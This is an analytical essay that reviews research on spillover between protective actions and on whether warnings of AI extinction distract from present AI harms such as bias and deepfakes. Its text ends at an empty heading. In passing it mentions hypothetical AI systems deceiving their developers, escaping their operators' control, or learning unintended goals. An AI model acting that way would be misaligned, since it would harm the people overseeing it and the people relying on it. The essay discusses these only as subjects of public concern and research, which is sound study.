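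The irrigation result appears to depend on two farmers. Only 8% of the farmers irrigated, and no questionnaire had more than 27 respondents. Suppose 23 farmers answered, 17 with storage and 2 with irrigation, which is close to the published percentages. If neither irrigator had storage, the correlation would be −0.52, the same as the published figure. If one of them had storage, it would be −0.17. Even if storage and irrigation were unrelated, there would be about a 6% chance that both irrigators lacked storage.

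The insurance result is stranger. Among the farmers, 74% had storage and 83% used crop insurance, so at least 57% had both. Two yes-or-no answers with those percentages can't have a correlation lower than about −0.27, so the published −0.47 must come from answers scored in some other way, a different set of respondents, or a mistake.

The same figures show that most of these farmers took several precautions. All of them had used futures contracts to price their crops in the 2001/02 season, and 83% also used insurance. Weber had counted the use of futures as a protective action in Illinois. People who stop after a single action wouldn't be expected to take several precautions. But the farmers may have taken them routinely, whereas the theory is about actions people take because they are worried.

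Even if the correlations were reliable, they wouldn't show that building a silo makes a farmer feel safe. Storage and insurance are partial substitutes, so a farmer with a silo may need insurance less. Farmers who had been in business longer were also less likely to use insurance, and they may have been more likely to have silos, which would produce a negative correlation even if neither precaution affected the other. The correlations also don't show which precaution came first.

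### Whether one green action reduces the next

Most of the better experiments come from research on spillover, the effect of one action on the likelihood of a later, related action. Spillover is negative if starting to save energy makes people less likely to save water, and positive if it makes them more likely to. People who save energy also tend to save water, but this could just be because some people care more about the environment than others. To measure spillover, researchers have to change the first behaviour and see what happens to the second.

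*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 results from 22 studies that did this. It expressed spillover as a standardised effect size, the difference between groups relative to how much individuals vary.

| What researchers measured after the first behaviour changed | Average spillover |
|---|---|
| Intention to do something else for the environment | +0.17 |
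| Actually doing something else | −0.03 |
| Support for environmental policy | −0.01 |

An effect of +0.17 means that the average person who had taken up the first behaviour intended to take up another more strongly than about 57% of people in the comparison group. For actual behaviour the figure would be 49%, so these people did about as much as the comparison group.

These averages are hard to reconcile with a strong and general single-action bias. Some people may still have the bias while others offset it in the average by becoming more willing to act. The averages also include people who weren't especially worried about the environment, and Weber's theory applies to people who act because they are worried.

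Positive spillover was most likely when the two behaviours were similar. This fits poorly with Weber's explanation. Similar behaviours tend to address the same danger, so one should weaken the motive for the other more than it would for a dissimilar behaviour. However, someone who has learned to save electricity may find it easy to save gas, and this could outweigh any loss of motivation.

### Saving energy and supporting a carbon tax

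The most cited evidence for negative spillover concerns public policy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, used the campaign as the basis for survey experiments with more than 14,000 people. Before saying whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions, some participants, chosen at random, ticked off the steps they had taken to save energy.

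The people who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, according to *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017), Stanford University's account of the research. Werfel also sent the checklist to about 200 people who had earlier answered without it. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most, compared with their earlier answers.

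The experiment varied only whether people reported their energy savings before answering, not how much they saved, so it shows the effect of reminding people what they have done. Someone who remembers insulating the loft may feel that the government should now leave them alone, even if they didn't feel that way when they insulated it.

The details fit Weber's theory badly. If any single action relieves people's worry, one action should reduce support for the tax about as much as ten. But the effect grew with the number of actions, and a checklist with a single, very easy action had no effect. In another version, people only ticked a box to say that they thought recycling was important, which is hardly an action, and they became 15% less likely to support the tax.

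Werfel's explanation is that people felt enough progress was already happening. Those who filled in the checklist rated individual action as more important relative to government regulation, and energy and the environment as less important issues. They were also more likely to say that saving energy and protecting the environment shouldn't be a top national priority. This isn't evidence that they felt less worried, because people can give an issue lower priority while worrying about it just as much. Werfel also tested moral licensing by making people feel morally good about themselves, but Kubota reports that the results were inconclusive.

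*Moderating spillover*, a later set of experiments, found that reminding people of their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces their support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that individuals rather than industry bore the policy's costs. This suggests that people who have already made sacrifices object to making more, which is closer to a limit on how much they will sacrifice than to a loss of worry.

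People can also become less keen on a costly policy when a cheap one is available. In American survey experiments, about 61% of people supported a carbon tax when they considered it first, but only 43% did after considering a "nudge" that would sign households up to green electricity unless they opted out. Across the environmental experiments, the standardised effect was about 0.30. A nudge towards retirement saving did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to approve two policies.

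If this were a single-action bias, considering the tax first should also have reduced support for the nudge, but that support stayed at about 86% in either order. Only the expensive measure lost support when people considered the cheap one first. Telling people how little the nudge would achieve restored support for the tax, which suggests that they had overestimated the nudge's effect. They were also making choices in a survey, so nobody had yet acted.

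### Learning about flights and losing interest in marches

Information about personal behaviour may by itself reduce interest in collective action. In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 3,895 Americans whether they could commit to 21 personal actions, such as eating less meat, and five collective ones, such as voting for candidates with strong climate policies or joining a march. Participants answered on a scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("absolutely yes").

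One group then learned how effective the 21 personal actions were. Another guessed how each action ranked before seeing the right answer, and a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. No group received information about how effective collective action was. Afterwards, everyone rated their commitment again.

| Group | Change in commitment to collective action |
|---|---|
| Read Dickens | −0.88 |
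| Received information | −2.09 |
| Guessed, then saw the answer | −2.65 |

Commitment to collective action fell 1.2 points more in one group, and 1.8 points more in the other, than in the control group. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they could matter if collective action achieves much more than personal action. Stanford University's report on the study cites an estimate that a single vote in a recent Canadian election could be more than 20 times as effective as skipping a long flight.

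The participants had not taken a first action, so one action can't have relieved their worry and prevented the next. A more likely explanation is that 21 examples of personal behaviour made collective action seem irrelevant. Goldwert and colleagues suggest that people came to think collective action was less effective, but their evidence is weak. Participants rated effectiveness only after the intervention, so there was no earlier rating for comparison, and the "changes" in perceived effectiveness that the paper reports are almost identical to the changes in commitment.

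### Worry between the first step and the second

None of these spillover tests shows that worry fell after a first action. Maki and colleagues combined results on intentions, behaviour and policy support, and called for research to measure the processes behind spillover. Werfel measured how important people thought the issue was. Goldwert and colleagues asked how great a threat climate change posed to human civilisation, but only once, at the end. Comparing the three groups' answers would have been a rough check on whether information about personal behaviour made people feel safer.

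*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports the closest evidence, from an experiment in New Zealand with 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties not run as commercial farms. Some owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste for the climate. Reading this lowered their support for national climate policy, and the drop was larger among people who were very worried about climate change.

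Manaaki Whenua explains crowding out much as Weber does, saying that an initial action can reduce people's worry and with it their sense that policy is necessary. The stronger effect in worried people fits this explanation, because someone who isn't worried has no worry to reduce. But worried people probably supported climate policy more to begin with, so they had more support to lose. The study compared people by how worried they were, which doesn't show whether anyone's worry fell, and the participants had only read about taking action.

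A game could test the explanation more directly. Suppose every player has £50 and a 30% chance of losing £40 of it. Players can have two shields, which cost £1 each. Each shield lowers the chance of loss by 10 percentage points, so it is worth £4 on average. Half the players, chosen at random, have to buy the first shield themselves. The computer buys it for the other players, using those players' money. All players now have £49 and a 20% chance of losing £40. They rate how worried they are and then decide whether to buy the second shield.

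Both groups have the same money, face the same remaining risk and are offered the same shield, so a limited budget, a sensible decision to stop or a substitute could not explain a difference between them. Moral licensing would also be unlikely, since buying a shield in a game is hardly a good deed. If the players who bought the first shield themselves were less worried and bought fewer second shields, that would be the first direct support for Weber's explanation. If they bought fewer but were just as worried, people would tend to stop after one action, but not because they were less worried.

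## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present AI harms

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of industry leaders and scientists signed it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the next day, argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that industry leaders who really think their next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once.

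Other critics went further and said that the warnings did damage, because they drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Their argument has four premises:

1. The public and governments have limited attention and political will.
2. Warnings of extinction take a share of it.
3. Without the warnings, that share would have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve it more.

If all four are true, anyone who cares about the people AI is harming now should want fewer warnings of extinction.

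### The people who make the argument

Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue that institutions have finite attention just as people do, and that people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so a whole society can focus on the same thing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the argument in terms of talent and funding as well as attention. On this view, warnings about extinction lead to "deferred justice", because fairness for marginalised people has to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

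Hanna and Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, argue that attention should go to harms such as wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. They think the distraction worked in the summer of 2023, when executives from AI companies met President Biden and made voluntary commitments to reduce the most significant risks from AI. Hanna and Bender call the commitments toothless and criticise them for hinting at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real harms.

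The argument can fail even if attention is scarce and the warnings take some of it. Suppose a senator spends ten hours a month on technology policy, four on deepfakes and six on rural broadband. After a hearing on human extinction, she starts spending three hours a month on that. If those hours come from the time she spent on broadband, the victims of deepfakes have lost nothing. They may have gained if the hearing made her more suspicious of AI companies.

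### Whether the trade would be a bad one

Hanna and Bender regard extinction by AI as a fantasy, and if they are right, any attention it gets is wasted. The Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) rejects such dismissals in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

The main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather might make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. With AI, the possible loss is eight billion people. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the extinction risk we should accept. Even that would be a lot, since a 1 in 10 million chance of killing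 eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

According to Price, those who want to set aside the risk of extinction would have to show that it is tiny, and Nature's editors can't have had the expertise to do that when leading AI scientists disagree with them.

This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the risk, but it doesn't show how much attention the risk deserves. A risk can justify funding several hundred researchers without justifying front-page coverage. Price accepts that time and money are finite, and thinks this is a reason to study short-term and long-term risks together, since specialists who ignore each other waste effort. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue similarly that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

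Whether it is bad to trade attention to present harms for attention to extinction depends mostly on how likely extinction is. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Someone who believes that figure and someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion will disagree about how much attention the risk deserves, and experiments on newspaper readers cannot resolve that disagreement.

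### The charge that the warnings serve AI companies

Nature gave two reasons why doomsday talk helps the industry. The idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists other versions of this argument. For example, warnings make a company's products look powerful and let it call for regulation in public while avoiding rules for "lesser" technologies that could never kill everyone. Academics with no stake in the industry may unintentionally promote its interests by repeating the warnings.

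In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch finds the timing suspicious because politicians were then negotiating the European Union's AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits.

Critics still make this charge. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Technology leaders answer that they are only warning people about an inevitable future, according to an extract from the same BBC article in Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*.

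A warning can be true even if it benefits a company. Smoke detector manufacturers benefit from people's fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. A motive to distract people also does not show that anyone was distracted.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assess the charge by asking whether each supposed effect of extinction talk exists, whether extinction talk causes it and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They aren't entirely neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for the moratorium.

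They agree that investment has boomed. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it excited investors and alarmed everyone else. They also agree that executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but so are executives in other industries, who usually play down the dangers of their products. AlgorithmWatch makes the same observation about the nuclear industry and concludes that AI companies have invented a new trick, but the difference could equally be a reason to doubt that there is a trick. Swoboda and colleagues point out that telling officials your product may kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation, because the officials may believe it.

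Companies could still benefit from the way a law defines its scope. Suppose a law covers only AI systems that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. A company could publicly support it and go on selling software that cost less to train and rejects job applicants from certain neighbourhoods. That software would remain unregulated even if voters worried about it as much as before. Warnings about extinction would be to blame only if legislators would otherwise have passed a law on hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues accept that rules for future systems could distract in this way, but they find little sign that political leaders have taken that approach.

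### Why one fear about AI might strengthen another

People who hear a new reason to fear AI seldom conclude that their old reasons were mistaken. A woman who reads that an AI system deceived its developers, for example, may become more suspicious of the chatbot her son talks to. Swoboda and colleagues add that extinction could happen in many ways, so thinking about it leads people to consider other risks too. On this view, worries about AI are usually complements, meaning that an increase in one increases others.

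At least one prominent critic no longer believes that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the May 2023 reply to the extinction statement, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about this, both for individual people's opinions and for the groups that influence policy. He said that campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate.

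But even if concern about present harms and concern about extinction reinforce each other, the remedies can still compete for money and engineers' time. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive text from a model's training data. Someone concerned with present harms might make this a priority, while someone worried about extinction might think it does nothing to reduce that risk. If both work for the same company, its engineers have to divide their time between the two plans.

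### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments in 2024. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential risk, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

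Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, and in May they rated each outcome's likelihood and impact instead. In June they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. The 95% intervals are approximate and are calculated from the published effects and p-values. Where the article prints a p-value as 0.00, the interval is the widest one consistent with that rounded value.

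| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.08 to +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Capability for existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | +0.08 to +0.42 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | +0.01 to +0.61 | 0.25 |
| Capability for present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.05 to +0.31 | 0.00 |
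| Capability for present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | +0.02 to +0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability for present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to +0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.03 to +0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to +0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to +0.40 | 0.67 |

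Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so the p-values need adjusting. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four results would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Reading headlines about existential risk made participants think AI more capable of causing it. If the distraction hypothesis were true, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. Instead, six of the seven ratings rose. The only one that was clearly significant after adjustment, a rise of 0.18 in February, suggests priming.

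That rise may not mean much, though, because the control group read nothing. Reading anything about AI, not just about extinction, could have caused it. Five headlines about immensely powerful machines may make AI seem more powerful, in which case they should also have raised people's ratings of AI's capability for good.

The best evidence for distraction is that the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points in the May experiment, equivalent to 42 people in every 100 lowering their answer by a point. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the 0.05 threshold, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the result, because 0.051 is practically the same strength of evidence as 0.049. A stronger reason for doubt is that perceived impact rose slightly in the June experiment, which had more participants.

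The May and June results differ by more than would usually happen by chance if the true effect were the same both times. The questionnaires may explain the difference. In May each participant rated only one statement of each kind, while in June each rated all of them in random order. Many people in the June control group had therefore read several statements about AI catastrophe before they rated the impact of present harms. If extinction makes biased software seem less significant by comparison, the June questionnaire would have lowered the control group's ratings too, and the headlines would have seemed to make no difference. Comparing people in Hoes and Gilardi's data who rated present harms early with those who rated them late could test this guess.

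Whatever they had read, participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because extinction would presumably have more impact than biased decisions or lost jobs. Perhaps they found extinction hard to imagine, or they rated present harms so high that the scale left little room above them.

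In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. But the study measured judgments of capability, likelihood and impact rather than feelings, so its results are weak evidence about the finite pool of worry.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the outcomes and to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. A signature would be closer to action than a rating. But their article concentrates on the ratings and on the effects of the existential headlines. It gives no estimate of how headlines about present harms changed ratings of existential risk, although one group in the experiments read such headlines.

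### What the experiments can't rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove there is no effect. In June the interval for the perceived impact of present harms ran from −0.18 to +0.40, so the data are consistent with a small fall, no change or a modest rise.

To show that the headlines do no important damage, a researcher would have to decide beforehand how large a fall would matter, then show that the interval excludes any fall of that size or more. If a fall of 0.3 points on the ten-point scale would matter, the June result passes this test and the May result fails it. The average of the two is a fall of about 0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05, which also narrowly fails.

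The headlines may also have been too weak to reduce other worries by a detectable amount. If worry is a fixed pool, a 0.28-point rise in worry about extinction would lower other worries by 0.28 points in total. Split equally among, say, seven other worries, including present AI harms, that is only 0.04 points each. The February experiment could not have detected such a small change, since its interval for present harms extended about 0.13 points either side of the estimate. But a year of alarming news might raise worry about extinction by much more than 0.28 points.

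A more basic problem is that the questionnaire may have undone any distraction, because a question about biased algorithms reminds people of them. Hoes and Gilardi could have looked for distraction by first asking people what came to mind when they thought about the dangers of AI.

Reading five headlines also didn't reduce the time participants had for present harms. They could read about extinction for a minute and still rate every statement in the questionnaire, whereas an editor or a committee chair has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, makes the same distinction. It considers the experiments evidence against distraction in individuals, but not against distraction in funding, regulation or political agenda-setting.

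In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her wording is more cautious than the article's title, which says that the narratives "do not distract".

### Later experiments with messages about AI

Researchers have since run other experiments in which people read different messages about AI, but most of these experiments tested which messages work, not whether one concern displaces another.

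Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

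A forced-choice test like this can't show whether a message about extinction makes people care less about jobs.

But Trippenbach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the warnings have taken much of the public's attention. They report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement and the moratorium letter. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches show only what people look up, and officials may have paid more attention to the warnings than the public did. The researchers are also promoting a strategy of campaigning on jobs and children to get voters to demand rules that would reduce catastrophic risk.

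*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read one of four texts: a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy, one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, or a Wired article that discussed AI without mentioning existential risk. The Wired article is a better control than no reading because it separates the effect of reading about catastrophe from the effect of reading about AI. But the experiment was meant to compare experts' reactions to arguments for AI safety, not to test whether they became less concerned about present harms.

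*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. The experiment varied whether the risks of AI were visible or invisible and which of six sources, such as scientists, governments or AI companies, the information came from. Zhang measured fear of AI, which is closer to worry than any of Hoes and Gilardi's three main ratings. But a single score for fear of AI can't show whether fear of one AI risk has replaced fear of another.

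*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, before and after the talk. Attendees gave their views on the size of the existential risk, their confidence in that estimate and how much of a priority the risk should be. The survey did not include the same questions about deepfakes or biased decisions. Those questions would have made it a small test of whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, among people who had spent a whole event on the subject rather than a minute reading headlines. The test would still have needed a comparison group that did not attend.

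### Laws, searches and grants

The other way to test the distraction hypothesis is to look at what governments, donors and researchers did once extinction was in the news. Swoboda and colleagues cite Grunewald, who did this in 2023 by examining policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of people who campaign on present harms, and grants to their organisations. Grunewald also compared AI with environmentalism, where few people complain that concern about climate change distracts from habitat loss.

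The main piece of policy, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, although talk of extinction had peaked that spring. The AI Safety Summit that the British government held a few days later fits the distraction hypothesis better. Of its four round tables on risk, three were on subjects related to existential risk and one was on harms to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could handle present harms better. Whether that division of labour is sensible or a distraction depends on whether those governments act.

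Google searches for most of the campaigners and organisations that Grunewald checked held steady or grew after the spring of 2023. A statistical model linked a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk to a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumed that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald acknowledged was unrealistic.

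Grants grew too. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year.

None of these figures shows how much attention present harms would have had without the warnings. ChatGPT made people more interested in everything to do with AI, so the figures rule out a collapse in attention to present harms, but the warnings could still have slowed its rise.

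Some of the indicators have changed since 2023. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, including its protections against bias, in January 2025. Talk of extinction is unlikely to have caused this, since Trippenbach and colleagues describe the new administration's policy as favouring faster development over reducing risk of any kind. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024, but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He objected that the bill could burden companies and overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. Concern about other AI risks therefore helped to defeat a bill on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

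### Research papers and company rules

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) makes the most detailed recent case that concern about catastrophe has overshadowed present harms, particularly those to Black people. Silva used language models to help sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
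| Safety papers as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| AI ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025. The number of ethics papers still almost quadrupled over the whole period, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, however, their share fell to 4.2% in 2025. Safety papers may have crowded out ethics papers at these conferences, where the two fields compete most directly for places, or the conferences may have grown mainly by accepting more papers on other subjects.

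Most of the safety papers also aren't about extinction. Nearly three-quarters of them concern interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from the six years deal mainly with scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or keeping AI under control. Fear of catastrophe may have led some researchers and donors to interpretability, but a count of papers can't show how many.

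Even so, the new research rarely addresses the people AI harms today. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts, and none of the safety abstracts names Black communities. Whether the warnings took this research away from present harms depends on what the researchers and donors would have done without them. A donor who gives ten million dollars to interpretability because she fears extinction might otherwise have given it to malaria research. The warnings more plausibly drew away a computer science student who wants to make AI less harmful, because he writes only one thesis and might otherwise have written it about biased software.

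Perhaps the best evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is in AI companies' own rules. Leading developers publish frameworks that commit them to safeguards when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. According to Silva, these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for discrimination, such as a model that systematically disadvantages Black job applicants. Such rules could neglect present harms even if the public were as worried about those harms as ever. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that limiting the definition of AI safety to future catastrophes automatically gives research on present harms lower priority and excludes experts on those harms from political discussions.

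But the companies might have written no rules about discrimination even if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a framework can cover both. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. The AI developer Cohere's framework covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

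## Whether deepfakes, job losses and bias displace or prime concern about catastrophic AI risk

Hoes and Gilardi tested the worry that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. People who fear catastrophe suspect the reverse, that deepfakes, job losses and biased decisions leave the public with little concern for a disaster that might never come. But these harms may also convince people that a disaster is possible.

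### How present harms could displace catastrophe

Present harms could take up the time people give to AI, but that time can also grow. Someone who reads about AI for ten minutes a week and spends all ten on a deepfake scandal learns nothing about loss of control. However, the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2026). A scandal may therefore bring new attention to AI.

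Another possibility is that "AI risk" comes to mean the harms people already know. A senator who promised to do something about AI risk could pass a law against deepfakes, and voters might well think the senator had kept the promise, although the law did nothing to keep AI systems under control. This could happen without any of them becoming less worried about catastrophe. Polls can easily miss this change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious, but respondents could give that answer with either extinction or fake videos in mind.

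A vivid harm nearby can also make a distant one look speculative. A man whose neighbour lost £9,000 to a voice-cloning scam may find the idea of an AI escaping its operators far-fetched by comparison.

But people have to recognise a harm before it can overshadow other concerns. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students, most of them in computing or data science. The students rated their concern about named risks, such as bias and job displacement, and about ten uses of AI described without naming any risk, such as a platform that ranks job applicants. They were substantially more concerned about the named risks. People may therefore not see a biased hiring platform as a vivid harm until someone calls it biased. This is only a hint, because the sample was small and the named risks didn't include extinction.

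### How present harms could prime concern about catastrophe

Priming could start with a general unease about AI, as in affect generalisation. A woman who feels this unease after reading about layoffs may find every bad outcome more believable, including extinction.

Some poll answers seem to reflect general unease about AI. In October 2025, 53% of American adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Android Central (2025) reports that 61% in the same poll thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 14% must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, since a system less intelligent than humans could still start a war, but general unease seems a likelier explanation than a detailed theory.

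If a company can't stop its chatbot from encouraging a teenager to hurt himself, people may also doubt that it could control something far more powerful. This inference is reasonable, but only harms that the developers didn't intend support it. Layoffs don't support it, because they are mostly evidence that the software works.

Present harms may also lower trust in AI companies, which leaves people with less reason to believe the companies' assurances about catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans already had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust could also reduce concern about catastrophe, because some of those leaders have warned of extinction, and people who think they exaggerate to sell their products may dismiss the warnings.

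These possibilities predict different survey results. The table shows what researchers should find after a big deepfake scandal.

| What the scandal does | What surveys should find |
|---|---|
| Takes up the time people give to AI | Fewer people mention catastrophe unprompted, but they are as worried as before when a pollster asks about it |
| Makes "AI risk" mean deepfakes | More people call AI risk serious, and most give deepfakes as their example |
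| Makes catastrophe look speculative | People rate catastrophe as less likely |
| Spreads unease | Worries about AI of every kind rise, even those unrelated to deepfakes |
| Makes people doubt that developers have control | Catastrophe seems more likely, mainly to people who blame the developers and not the criminals |
| Lowers trust in AI companies | Worry about catastrophe rises most in people who have lost trust |

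Most polls just ask people how concerned they are about extinction. Their answers could stay the same even if deepfakes became the only AI topic they spent time on and what they understood "AI risk" to mean.

### How closely each harm resembles catastrophe

Deepfakes usually do harm because someone misuses software that works as its developers intended. In this respect, they are much more like terrorists using AI to design a virus than an AI system escaping control. Most people may already fear misuse more than loss of control. In a Quinnipiac University poll that asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing harm autonomously.

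The remedies for deepfakes and catastrophic AI risk overlap only partly. Developers can train a model to refuse to make a fake video of a senator or help with nerve gas. Labeling synthetic video and having banks call customers back before large transfers can help against deepfakes, but neither helps prevent a nerve gas attack.

Jobs disappear because AI does the work well enough and employers would rather pay for software than for staff, not because anyone has lost control of it. But the capability that lets AI replace workers also bears on catastrophic risk, since a system that can do most of what an engineer does could also do more damage if it escaped. Someone who has watched AI replace a whole department may find it easier to believe that AI could disable a power grid.

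Retraining and unemployment insurance help people who lose their jobs but don't make AI safer. Slower development might help with both problems, and many people want it. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 47% thought American AI companies should slow down, and another 30% thought they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

Of the three harms, bias has the cause most similar to that of loss of control. A company might train a program on its past hiring decisions to find good engineers, and the program might learn to mark women down because the company used to hire few of them. Nobody asked for that, and the developers may not notice for months. Researchers who fear catastrophe worry that a much more powerful system could similarly learn a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, then pursue it very effectively. Some of the remedies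 are similar too, such as testing systems before release and working out how they reach their decisions.

If people reasoned from causes, biased software should prime concern about catastrophe better than deepfakes or layoffs do. But fewer people worry about bias. In March 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 58% of Americans were very concerned about deepfakes, 48% about AI replacing human jobs, and 35% about AI reinforcing societal biases. Another 20% weren't sure how they felt about bias, more than for any of the other 14 harms on the list.

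### Small harms that add up

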